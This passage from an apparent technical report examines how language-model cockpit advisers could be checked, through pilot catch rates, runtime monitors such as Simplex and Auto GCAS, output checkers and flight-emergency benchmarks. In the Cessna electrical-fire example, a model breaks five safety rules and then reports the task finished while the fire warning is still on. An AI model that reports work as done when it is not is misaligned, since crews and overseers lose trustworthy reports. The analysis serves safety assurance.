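None of these methods shows that a language model's advice is always right, so most proposals rely on a pilot to catch the remaining errors. In an example with assumed numbers, if 2% of the advice is wrong and pilots catch 80% of the wrong advice, then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of all advice is both wrong and accepted. If many of the errors are plausible, with the right format and terms and a sensible-sounding reason, and the catch rate falls to 40%, then 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of all advice is wrong and accepted. That is three times as much, although the model is no less accurate.

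At one piece of advice per ten flight hours, these shares convert into hourly rates:

| Wrong advice that pilots catch | Wrong and accepted | Per flight hour | Compared with the major target of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 200 times too high |
| 40% | 1.2% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 120 times too high |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 times too high |
| 99.5% | 0.01% | 10⁻⁵ | Just meets it |

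The comparison is strict because it treats every accepted error as a major failure condition. If only one in 100 accepted errors were that serious, a catch rate of 80% would give 4 × 10⁻⁶ and meet the target, while 40% would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and narrowly miss it. The developer would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure. A more accurate model could meet the target without this adjustment if pilots caught 80% of its errors and it was wrong no more than once in 2,000 answers.

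The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that pilots catch the model's real errors at the same rate as the errors used to measure the catch rate. This is doubtful, because situations that are hard for the model may be hard for the pilot too. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy, with the model wrong on 1% of them and pilots catching 90% of those errors. On the remaining 10%, the model is wrong 11% of the time and pilots catch only 30% of the errors. The model is still wrong on 2% of all questions. If testers plant errors evenly across all questions, they will measure a catch rate of 84% and predict that errors will get through on 0.32% of questions. The true figure is 0.86%, because most of the model's errors occur on the hard questions, where pilots catch a smaller share.

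Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system of three voting versions, each run once a second and failing once in a million runs, has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the probability could be as high as 10⁻².

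Unlike those programs, a pilot can also check the gauge, though the model's explanation may influence how the pilot reads it. Only tests with pilots can show how much the gauge helps. By the rule of three, pilots would have to catch all of about 600 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99.5% of wrong advice. They would also have to be no more suspicious than on an ordinary flight, which is hard to arrange when researchers plant errors often enough to count.

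## Checking each output before it takes effect

Neither proof nor testing can show that a language model is reliable enough for a critical task. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, in which they verify a much smaller program and place it between the model and the aircraft to block unsafe outputs.

Checking each output works because an answer is often easier to check than to produce. A fast sorting program may be hard to verify, but a few lines of code can confirm that its output is in order and has no items missing. If the output fails the check, a slow and simple program can sort the items again. Steering commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the best one, but the checker only has to confirm that a simple backup could still keep the aircraft safe after the command.

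### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers originally used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017, at first for uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the parts in *ASTM F3269*, as they stood in the draft of that edition. The last column below shows what each part's job implies for the developer.

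| Part | What it does | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the task, for example as a neural network that steers | Nothing about its correctness, only that it can't corrupt the other parts |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for validity and consistency | Bad sensor data do not reach the trusted parts as good data |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both | It detects dangerous behaviour early enough for a recovery to work |
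| Switch | Hands control to the recovery function that the monitor selects | It switches whenever the monitor commands it |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with lower performance | It works from every state in which the monitor may call on it |

The trusted parts (the monitor, the switch and the recovery function) need the same assurance level as the task itself. If steering requires DAL A, they must meet DAL A, but the neural network need not. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the recovery function need not do the same job as the complex function it backs up. For example, a network might fly the most efficient route to a city while its backup can only circle at a safe height.

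F3269 also requires that, at every operating point of the complex function, such as each combination of speed and height, the developer has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid the complex function from operating there.

Mehmood (2021) describes a version of Simplex in which even the backup can be unverified. The backup supplies a sequence of commands in advance, which the monitor checks and stores. If a later proposal fails the check, the aircraft follows the stored sequence. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and its model of how the aircraft moves.

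### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS fits the Simplex pattern, except that the untrusted function is the pilot. ASTM (2021) uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example.

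A simplified calculation shows how the recovery manoeuvre determines when the monitor has to act. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path, so it follows an arc with a radius of v²/a = 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres and loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres before it levels out. If the pull starts below that height, the aircraft hits the ground. A monitor that acts two seconds earlier would take over 200 metres higher, where a pilot on an attack run may be diving on purpose.

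The designers therefore ranked their requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists them in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that is switched off can't protect anyone, and the FAA VAIL project, which works on similar systems, explains that pilots switch off automation that keeps interfering.

To measure what pilots would tolerate, the team had them fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety at that moment, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it still clears the ground. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding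 false alarms did the most to win their trust. They also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

Shapiro reports that in development tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for pull-ups like those tested is below about one in 560. In one early save, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before it recovered by itself.

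Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of its Israeli division gave these figures as a minimum when announcing a sale to Israel, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin also gives it on a page that still describes events of 2019 and 2020 as plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also install the system.

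The idea proved difficult to apply to another kind of flying. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested NASA's version for light aircraft on behalf of the FAA. In more than 60,000 simulated flights, it prevented 98.45% of ground collisions. They also ran it on recorded positions from over 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights, and it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of them. These flights totalled about 3,000 hours, so the rate was roughly one unneeded pull-up per hour. Most would have happened near airports, where pilots descend to land. The researchers suppressed the system around runways, but practice landings and emergency training still triggered it.

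### Format, commands and limits

Software can first check the form of a language model's output, rejecting any answer that does not fit an agreed format or that contains a command outside a permitted list. An output in the correct format can still be wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) sent language models 22,800 requests for academic references in a structured format. Of the outputs, 90.58% were well formed, but 50.29% of the references extracted from them were invalid. Developers can reduce format errors further by restricting the model to tokens that fit the format, but this does not make the content more accurate.

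The list of permitted commands can depend on the situation. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes software that lets a language model command a drone. If the drone's position data are missing or out of date, the software still accepts commands to land, return, hold or stop, but refuses commands to take off or navigate.

Software can check a model's numerical outputs against the aircraft's limits. In *PEACE* (2026), a language model plans a drone's flight, and a separate layer checks each movement command before the autopilot receives it. The layer changes any altitude outside a fixed range to the nearest limit, and it cancels commands that would take the drone outside a boundary around its take-off point. Since the check uses only geometry, engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the model.

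The checker still has to interpret each number correctly. While writing the MAVLink interface, its developers found five cases in which "20 m above home" had become a command to fly underground, because different parts of the code measured altitude from different points. If home is 100 metres above sea level, 20 metres above sea level is 80 metres underground, but a check that allows any number from 10 to 120 would accept the 20.

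A group of commands can also be dangerous even when every number in it is within its limit. For example, two aircraft could both be cleared to climb to the same permitted altitude. Mallard, the air traffic control program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), therefore simulates the next hour of traffic before it issues an instruction. It ties instructions to positions instead of clock times, such as "turn left when lateral separation exceeds 5 nautical miles", so they remain safe if an aircraft is late.

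### The order of actions

Engineers usually write rules about order in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. Air traffic control has a rule of this kind: a pilot must read safety-related instructions back to the controller. In temporal logic, this is

G (instruction → F readback)

which means that whenever there is an instruction, a readback follows at some point. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) checks spoken procedures against such formulas. For language models, a 2023 design known as the "safety chip" had already placed a temporal-logic checker between a model and a robot.

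*SafeMind* (2025) tested language models that plan actions for robots under several kinds of safety constraint. Rules about timing were the hardest for every planner, partly because the models miscounted steps. On tasks with such rules, an existing planner, MLDT, succeeded 20.4% of the time. The researchers' own agent, which checks all constraints just before each action, succeeded 84.0% of the time. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the check alone.

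A system that blocks every rule violation may still fail to complete the task. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a language model's plan before execution and then monitors each action. In five runs on a set of airline customer-service tasks, the agent never broke a rule, but its average score for tasks completed within the rules was only 50.8%. With up to eight attempts at a plan instead of three, the score reached 60.0%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* measures the share of tasks that an agent completes safely, not only the share of its actions that obey the rules. In a cockpit, extra attempts also take time. The rule check is almost instant, but at 20 seconds per answer, as in the earlier calculation, three more attempts would take a minute.

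Most of this evidence comes from tasks that are easier to specify than flying. *LogicGuard* (2025), another temporal-logic checker for language models, was tested on simulated household tasks and the game Minecraft.

### Quotations from the manual

A model that answers from an approved manual can quote the passage it relies on, and software can search the manual for exactly those words. *VetScore* (2026) applied this check to answers to veterinary questions. The source contained 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations word for word, but only 42% of those from the smaller Mistral Small 4. Most of the rest were faithful paraphrases or had harmless differences in format, but Mistral Small 4 had made up more than 14% of its quotations. An exact search catches every made-up quotation, but it also rejects the paraphrased and reformatted ones.

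A real quotation may still not support the advice attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used another language model to judge whether quotations that had passed the exact search supported the medical claims attached to them. On a strict standard, the quotations supported 36.2% of the claims by GPT-4.1 mini, 62.4% by GPT-5.4 mini and 79.0% by GPT-5 mini. On a lenient standard, they supported between 87% and nearly 100%, so most of the quotations that failed the strict standard were relevant but incomplete. An incomplete quotation can be dangerous in a cockpit, because "restart the engine" is an exact quotation from "Do not restart the engine".

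The model can also quote a source instead of writing its own text. *SEBRAG* (2025) gives a language model a tool that extracts a passage from aircraft maintenance documents to use as the answer. This rules out invented text, but the passage can still be the wrong one.

### Confidence and abstention

A system can also decline to answer when the model is unsure. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developer first collects n questions with known answers. For each one, the score is s = 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in the right answer. To miss the right answer on at most a share α of new questions, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

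k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If this score is q, the set for a new question contains every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

Suppose a developer has 99 questions and accepts a miss rate of 10%, so k = 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the set contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. After an engine failure, the model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to restarting the engine, 0.35 to leaving it off and 0.10 to waiting. The set contains the first two, so the system shows both or hands the question back to the crew.

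According to *CovNav* (2026), KnowNo applied this to robots in 2023, having the robot ask a person for help when more than one option remains. *CovNav* also reports that in tests on multiple-choice questions, language models' prediction sets contained the right answer as often as intended. In a five-step plan, if each step's set contains the right action 98% of the time and the steps are independent, all five sets do so only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time. *CoFineLLM* (2025) avoids this drop by giving each practice mission the score of its worst step, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also calibrates over whole sequences.

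Like the rule of three, the guarantee is an average over questions that resemble those in service, so a 10% target may not hold in rare emergencies. The target also applies to all sets together, so sets with only one option can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain one option and all 100 permitted misses fall among them, one in six of the answers that the crew sees without any warning is wrong. Very low miss rates also require a lot of data. For α = 10⁻⁵, the developer needs at least 99,999 questions with known answers. With fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to include every option.

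### An engine restart with two errors

Suppose the approved procedure for restarting an engine in flight has five steps. This one is invented and much simpler than a real one:

1. Thrust lever to idle.
2. Ignition on.
3. Starter on.
4. Fuel on when the engine core reaches 20% speed.
5. Starter off at 50% speed.

The model proposes setting the thrust lever to idle, turning the starter on, turning the fuel on at 20%, and then turning the ignition on. It has put ignition after fuel, so unburnt fuel could collect in the engine and then ignite all at once. It has also left out the last step, so the starter could run until it fails.

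| Check | Ignition after fuel | Missing "starter off" |
|---|---|---|
| Format and permitted commands | Missed | Missed |
| Numbers against limits | Missed | Missed |
| Rule: no fuel until ignition is on | Caught | Missed |
| Rule: "starter on" is always followed by "starter off" | Missed | Caught |
| Each line against the manual | Missed | Missed |
| Whole list against the manual page | Caught | Caught |
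| Confidence | Caught only if the model is unsure | Caught only if the model is unsure |

In temporal logic, the two rules are (¬fuel) U ignition and G (starter on → F starter off). A monitor that checks actions one at a time can block a fuel step that comes before ignition. But it can't detect a missing "starter off" while the sequence is running, because that step might still come. The checker therefore has to be given the whole plan before the first action. Even then, it catches the omission only if someone has written that rule.

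Comparing the whole list with the manual catches both errors without special rules, but then the system could just display the manual page. The rules are more useful when the model has to combine or adapt procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit.

Suppose the model lists all five restart steps correctly, but the crew had shut the engine down because it was losing oil. Every command is permitted, every number is within limits, the order is right and each line matches the manual. The advice is still wrong, because an engine without oil may seize or catch fire when restarted. An engineer could add a rule against restarting an engine after an oil warning. But if the other engine then fails too, a restart may be the crew's best chance, and the rule would block it. The engineer would have to foresee each such situation and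 write an exception for it.

Research on self-driving vehicles has the same gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime checks mostly consider local safety, such as avoiding a collision, and adds a check on whether a command leaves the rest of the mission possible. Such a check could reject a diversion that the aircraft doesn't have the fuel to complete. But if two airports were within reach and only one had a hospital for a sick passenger, the check could not choose between them without information about the passenger.

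### The cost of false alarms

Stricter checks block more good advice. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compared several ways of screening robot commands already known to be safe or unsafe. Checkers based on fixed constraints let through 26–39% of the unsafe commands. Checkers based on language models let through none, but blocked so many safe commands that the researchers consider them impractical. The researchers' own system, SafeGate, also let through no unsafe commands.

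When errors are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 answers, and a checker blocks 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It blocks 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so 73% of its alarms are false. If a better model is wrong in only two of 1,000 answers, the same checker blocks about two wrong answers and 50 right ones, so about 97% of its alarms are false and a crew would soon learn to ignore them.

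Auto GCAS can avoid much of this by waiting until a crash is almost certain, because the evidence gets stronger as the aircraft nears the ground. A checker for advice has to judge the answer when the model gives it, because waiting would not make the answer any easier to judge.

### No obvious fallback for advice

Auto GCAS also has a recovery that is nearly always safe, because climbing takes an aircraft away from the ground. A drone can often hover or land. The simplest fallback when a check rejects the model's advice is to show nothing, which is safe if the crew can manage without the model. But the crew may have spent 20 seconds waiting for the answer, and crews who have relied on the model for years may be slower with the printed checklist than crews today.

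Other fallbacks need their own evidence. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, lets language models propose solutions but relies on validated calculation programs, with a rules engine deciding between them. This suits questions that can be answered by calculation, such as how much fuel a diversion needs. For an engine warning, the fallback could be a lookup table that brings up the approved checklist page. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests advice for industrial plants through a series of checks, states that these checks do not carry the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

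If F3269's coverage rule applied to advice as it does to steering, a model advising the crew could answer only where a checker can recognise a bad answer and a verified fallback exists. An engine warning with its own checklist might meet both conditions. Crews would most want advice in a situation such as a failed engine combined with a sick passenger and bad weather at the nearest airport, but no single checklist covers all three.

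## Tests in simulated cockpits without a pilot

Simulators let researchers test a language model in thousands of emergencies without endangering anyone. Researchers can also score the model's actions instead of its text, because the software records the final position of every switch. Since no pilot is present to catch errors, the results show how the model performs alone, not how a crew would perform with it.

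### How AeroCopilotBench works

*AeroCopilotBench*, by a team at Beihang University in China, covers two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The researchers took 12 emergency procedures from the aircraft's handbooks, such as restarting an engine in flight, and varied the starting conditions to produce 73 tasks.

The model plays the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and works the switches while the other pilot flies. It receives one message from the captain, who then does not intervene. It can read instruments, set switches and levers, look up weather, airport data and regulations, and declare the job finished. Nobody approves its actions, so it has more authority than a cockpit adviser.

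The model can't observe everything about the aircraft. For example, it can read the fire warning, but it can't directly observe or change whether a fire is burning. The simulator puts the fire out only when the model has met the conditions derived from the handbook, which may include performing steps in a certain order, so the model can't succeed just by reporting that the fire is out.

Each task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end, some of which the researchers mark as critical. The tasks also contain 259 safety rules, which apply throughout the run. One rule forbids opening the cabin vents while a fire is still burning. Another forbids feathering the healthy engine's propeller (turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it produces no thrust). A third requires the model to set the best gliding speed among its first actions after an engine failure. A violation counts even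 if the model later undoes the action. The simulator carries out unsafe commands without warning the model. A run succeeds only if every final condition holds and the model has broken no rule.

The researchers checked each task with two simple programs before the test. A program that did nothing had to score zero, and one that followed a reference solution had to get full marks without breaking a rule.

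### What happened in 2,628 runs

Twelve models attempted each task three times. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Runs that succeeded safely | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs with no safety violation | Runs that met the critical goals but not all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% | 30.6% |
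| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 48.4% |

Across all 12 models, 1,604 runs failed. In 1,068 of these, about two thirds, the model met the critical goals but left other required steps undone. In 516 it missed a critical goal. In the remaining 20 it did everything the task required but broke a safety rule.

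GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of its 219 runs. It met the critical goals in 54 of the 60 runs it failed, and it broke a safety rule in only six runs. Some of its omissions were minor, such as leaving the cabin heat off after a fire. Others reduced the crew's protection against a second failure, such as leaving a backup battery disconnected. The benchmark counts both as failures. This is reasonable for a system that is supposed to complete a checklist, but it makes the success rate a poor measure of danger.

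The results also varied between identical attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs and succeeded three times in a row on 53.4% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and each run were independent, that share would be about 38% (0.726³). It was higher because the model's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Across all models, 30.6% of model-task combinations had both successes and failures. The simulator always responds to the same commands in the same way, so the variation came from the models, even though the researchers set a low temperature of 0.2. Of the 25 omissions they recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were steps it carried out in another run of the same task, so a lack of knowledge evidently doesn't explain most of them. A correct response to an emergency in a demonstration would therefore give an airline limited grounds to expect the same in flight.

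Performance also differed greatly between procedures. In the Piper tasks for an engine failure in flight, the model must identify the dead engine and shut it down, the same choice as in the oil-pressure example. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. For an engine fire on the same aircraft, each succeeded in only one of 12 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a lower overall score than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in eight.

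### An electrical fire in a Cessna 172

Electrical fires on the Cessna were among the hardest tasks. Nine of the 12 models never completed one. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Switch off the standby battery, the main battery and the alternator.
2. Close the cabin vents and turn off heating and air.
3. Use the fire extinguisher.
4. Switch off the avionics and the remaining electrical equipment.
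5. Make sure that the fire is out.
6. Open the vents to clear the smoke and, if the flight needs electricity, restore power step by step.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the first four steps, except that it left the standby battery armed because, it wrote, the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". This is correct for an ordinary flight but wrong in an electrical fire, because a battery that supplies power when the main source fails can also keep feeding the fault.

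The simulator therefore kept the fire burning and the warning on. The model read the warning five more times, inferred it might stay lit until reset, and carried on with the last step. It took five forbidden actions in opening the vents and restoring the main power and avionics. Then it reported that the job was finished while the fire warning was still on.

A checker like the one described in the previous section could have blocked those five actions with a rule against opening vents or restoring power while the warning is on. A pilot reading the checklist alongside the model could have intervened even earlier, at the first item. But a pilot who only listened to the model's explanation would have heard a sensible reason for leaving the battery alone.

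Other models made the same kind of error. The Piper's handbook procedure for an engine fire includes opening the cowl flap, a small door that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers studied closed it instead, to starve the fire of oxygen. In a high-voltage failure on the Cessna, all four left a set of avionics on, contrary to the handbook, on the grounds that it was essential for navigation and communication.

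These errors also seem to decline more slowly as models improve. The researchers took 20 tasks from the four procedures in which such shared reasons occurred and compared them with 20 other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80% of runs on the comparison tasks but only 40% on the tasks where general knowledge misleads.

### The models had no handbook

The researchers gave the models no emergency procedures and no tool for looking up checklists. The models' standing instructions were to recall the procedures from their own aviation knowledge. No sensible developer would build a cockpit product this way. The 72.6% figure measures memory and execution together, so it does not estimate how well a system with the right manual page would do.

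Supplying the handbook page would probably help most with errors of general knowledge, since a model that can read "Cowl Flap - OPEN" has less reason to guess. In a review of 557 failed runs by four models, the researchers found such reasoned departures from the handbook in 39.1%. But in 54.4% of the runs, the model left out a step it carried out elsewhere, or undid a correct setting, without giving any reason. A checklist in the input might reduce these omissions too, though the test can't show by how much. A manual page may not correct mistakes about the aircraft itself, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro treating the fire warning as out of date.

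A system with manuals would probably succeed more often when the model has the correct page, but it could also retrieve the wrong page, which this test does not cover. The benchmark score therefore can't be treated as a lower limit on such a system's performance.

### Answering questions and carrying out procedures

Developers often test aviation knowledge with questions, which are much easier to write than a simulated cockpit is to build. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tests operational knowledge this way, for business uses such as documentation, training material and customer service. To find out whether good answers predict good performance, *AeroCopilotBench* gave six of its models 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from flight manuals, regulations and the two handbooks.

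The six models answered between 74.4% and 89.2% of the questions correctly, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar quiz scores, but Qwen succeeded in 18.7% of cockpit runs and DeepSeek in 46.1%. Part of the gap between quiz and cockpit results comes from the scoring, because a run with 15 required settings fails if one is wrong, while a quiz gives credit for each right answer. If a model got each of 15 settings right 95% of the time, independently, it would complete only 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% of runs. One wrong setting can also make a procedure fail in a real emergency, so a high quiz score is weak evidence that a system can carry out or dictate a whole procedure.

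### Predicting the next second of flight

Two related benchmarks use recordings of real flights, but test predictions instead of actions. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 708 flight segments from two types of light aircraft flying circuits around an airfield. A language model receives the aircraft's recent state as a list of numbers and has to predict its next state, including speed, altitude and the angles of pitch and roll.

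Their score gives 60% of the weight to accuracy and 40% to what they call instruction adherence and safety compliance. The second part is

0.5 × completeness + 0.3 × validity + 0.2 × format

so it mostly rewards a model for filling in the form correctly, and has no separate term for danger. One of the 41 models, QVQ-72B-Preview, gave a complete answer only 2.7% of the time but still scored 64 out of 100, because the few answers it gave were accurate. A cockpit function that stays silent 97% of the time would be useless.

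FlightPatchNet, a conventional program built for forecasting, had an average error of 7.01 on the benchmark's combined measure, while the language models had errors between 11.28 and 13.59. In climb and approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, while FlightPatchNet's stayed below 8. An aircraft maker would have little reason to choose a language model for this task.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FLY-EVAL++*, used the same recordings and separated safety from accuracy. Safety here means that a prediction is close enough to the truth for the decisions that depend on it. An airspeed error below 0.5 knots earns full marks, and an error of 5 knots or more earns none. For altitude, the limits are 1 foot and 10 feet. The researchers screened 66 models and fully scored 21. Of the other 45, 30 did not reliably return complete answers in the required format.

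DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 92% for accuracy when they predicted the next second from a single snapshot, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.5% for safety and Gemini 3 Pro 92.7%. The accuracy scores probably don't show this difference largely because they divide each error by the full range that the quantity can take. The benchmark's plausible range for altitude runs from −1,000 to 60,000 feet. An error of 10 feet reduces the safety score for altitude to zero, but if the accuracy score uses that range, the same error counts as only 10 / 61,000 ≈ 0.016% and hardly affects the average.

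In the same data, the gap depends heavily on the task. When the models received three consecutive states instead of one, DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.0% for safety and Gemini 3 Pro 98.4%. When they had to predict three steps ahead, they scored 73.3% and 75.2%. The large difference appeared only when the models had to guess the aircraft's motion from a single state. The gap also depends on the definition of safety, since the models barely differed when Wu, Fang and colleagues scored only whether predicted values fell within broad limits.

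This kind of safety score also does not measure whether the flight is safe. A model that correctly predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground in the next second gets a perfect score. The problem with averaging also applies to cockpit advisers, because an average score can hide errors that matter to a pilot.

### Tests with the manuals supplied

The early study *Virtual Co-Pilot* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model access to manuals. The model used a lone pilot's instruction and data from the cockpit instruments to find the applicable procedure. It analysed the situation correctly in 90.5% of cases and retrieved the right procedure information in 86.5%. Models have changed so much since early 2024 that these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the study measured retrieval separately, which later projects have not always done.

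*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, running a detailed model of the Airbus A320neo. When a warning sounds or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, and weather and runway information for nearby airports. It then finds the ten most relevant passages in the manuals and sends everything to GPT-4o, which writes a short recommendation.

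They tested the system in two scenarios. In one, an aircraft flying from Miami to San Francisco had more fuel in one wing than in the other. The system identified a possible leak and ranked the airports the crew could divert to. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. The system advised the crew to continue the landing because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

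Three professional pilots flew these scenarios, so the test involved people as well as the machine, but nobody scored the advice against a correct answer or counted errors. The pilots liked the comparison of airports best, and all three wanted to speak to the system instead of typing. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster than those who didn't, though Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. With three pilots and two scenarios, the difference could easily be due to chance. Stanford (2026) reports that its engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have since tested an emergency assistant in a simulator and a Learjet.

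AeroCopilotBench has the scoring that LeRAAT lacked, but it doesn't include manuals as LeRAAT did. A fairly inexpensive experiment would be to repeat its 73 tasks three times, once with the correct handbook page, once with the page that a search returns, and once with the page for the wrong aircraft. The differences would show how many failures come from memory, how many come from search, and how many remain when the model has the right text.

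### What a simulated success is worth

When a model breaks a real rule in a simulator, the failure is useful evidence even if the simulator is crude. A success is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have left out something that would have made the model fail.

*AeroCopilotBench*, for example, does not account for time. The same sequence of commands leads to the same result however long the model thinks between them. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 13 turns and 51 tool calls per run. This may be acceptable for an alternator failure in cruise, but the 12 procedures also include an engine failure just after take-off, when the aircraft may be on the ground before the model has finished.

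The fire warning is also simplified, because it goes out when the simulated fire does. In a real light aircraft, the crew usually notices an electrical fire by smoke or smell and has to judge by the same signs whether it has stopped. A model that handles the simulated fire perfectly may still be unable to work from a frightened pilot's description of a smell. X-Plane reproduces the aircraft's movement and systems in more detail, but that doesn't by itself make the simulated conversation more realistic.

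Each task also follows a single handbook procedure, so none combines several emergencies. The overall score depends on how many tasks the researchers wrote for each procedure. If every procedure counts equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from 72.6% to 65.6%. Neither figure accounts for how often real crews face each emergency. Even a perfect record would prove little about rare errors. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all 36 runs with a failed Piper engine, but by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, or higher if repeated runs of the same 12 tasks are not independent.

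The models may also have trained on the two handbooks, which are public, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Pilots learn from the same handbooks, so this is fair in a test of recalling procedures, but the results may not carry over to an airliner whose manuals are confidential. Training on the test itself would be a more serious problem. The researchers plan to release the tasks, the scoring code and the recorded runs so that others can check the work. Later models may then learn from the solutions, and it would be unclear whether a higher score came from handling emergencies better or from remembering the tasks. An authority that wanted to rely on such a test would need to keep a private set of tasks and replace it regularly.

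### Adaptive stress testing

Mature systems fail so rarely that almost all random simulation runs end without a failure. If one simulated encounter in a million ends in a near-collision, engineers have to run about a million to see one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a program to search for the most likely failures.

Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the ACAS Xu networks, while the FAA was developing it. Their simulator included the aircraft, the sensors, the pilots' reactions and ACAS X. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

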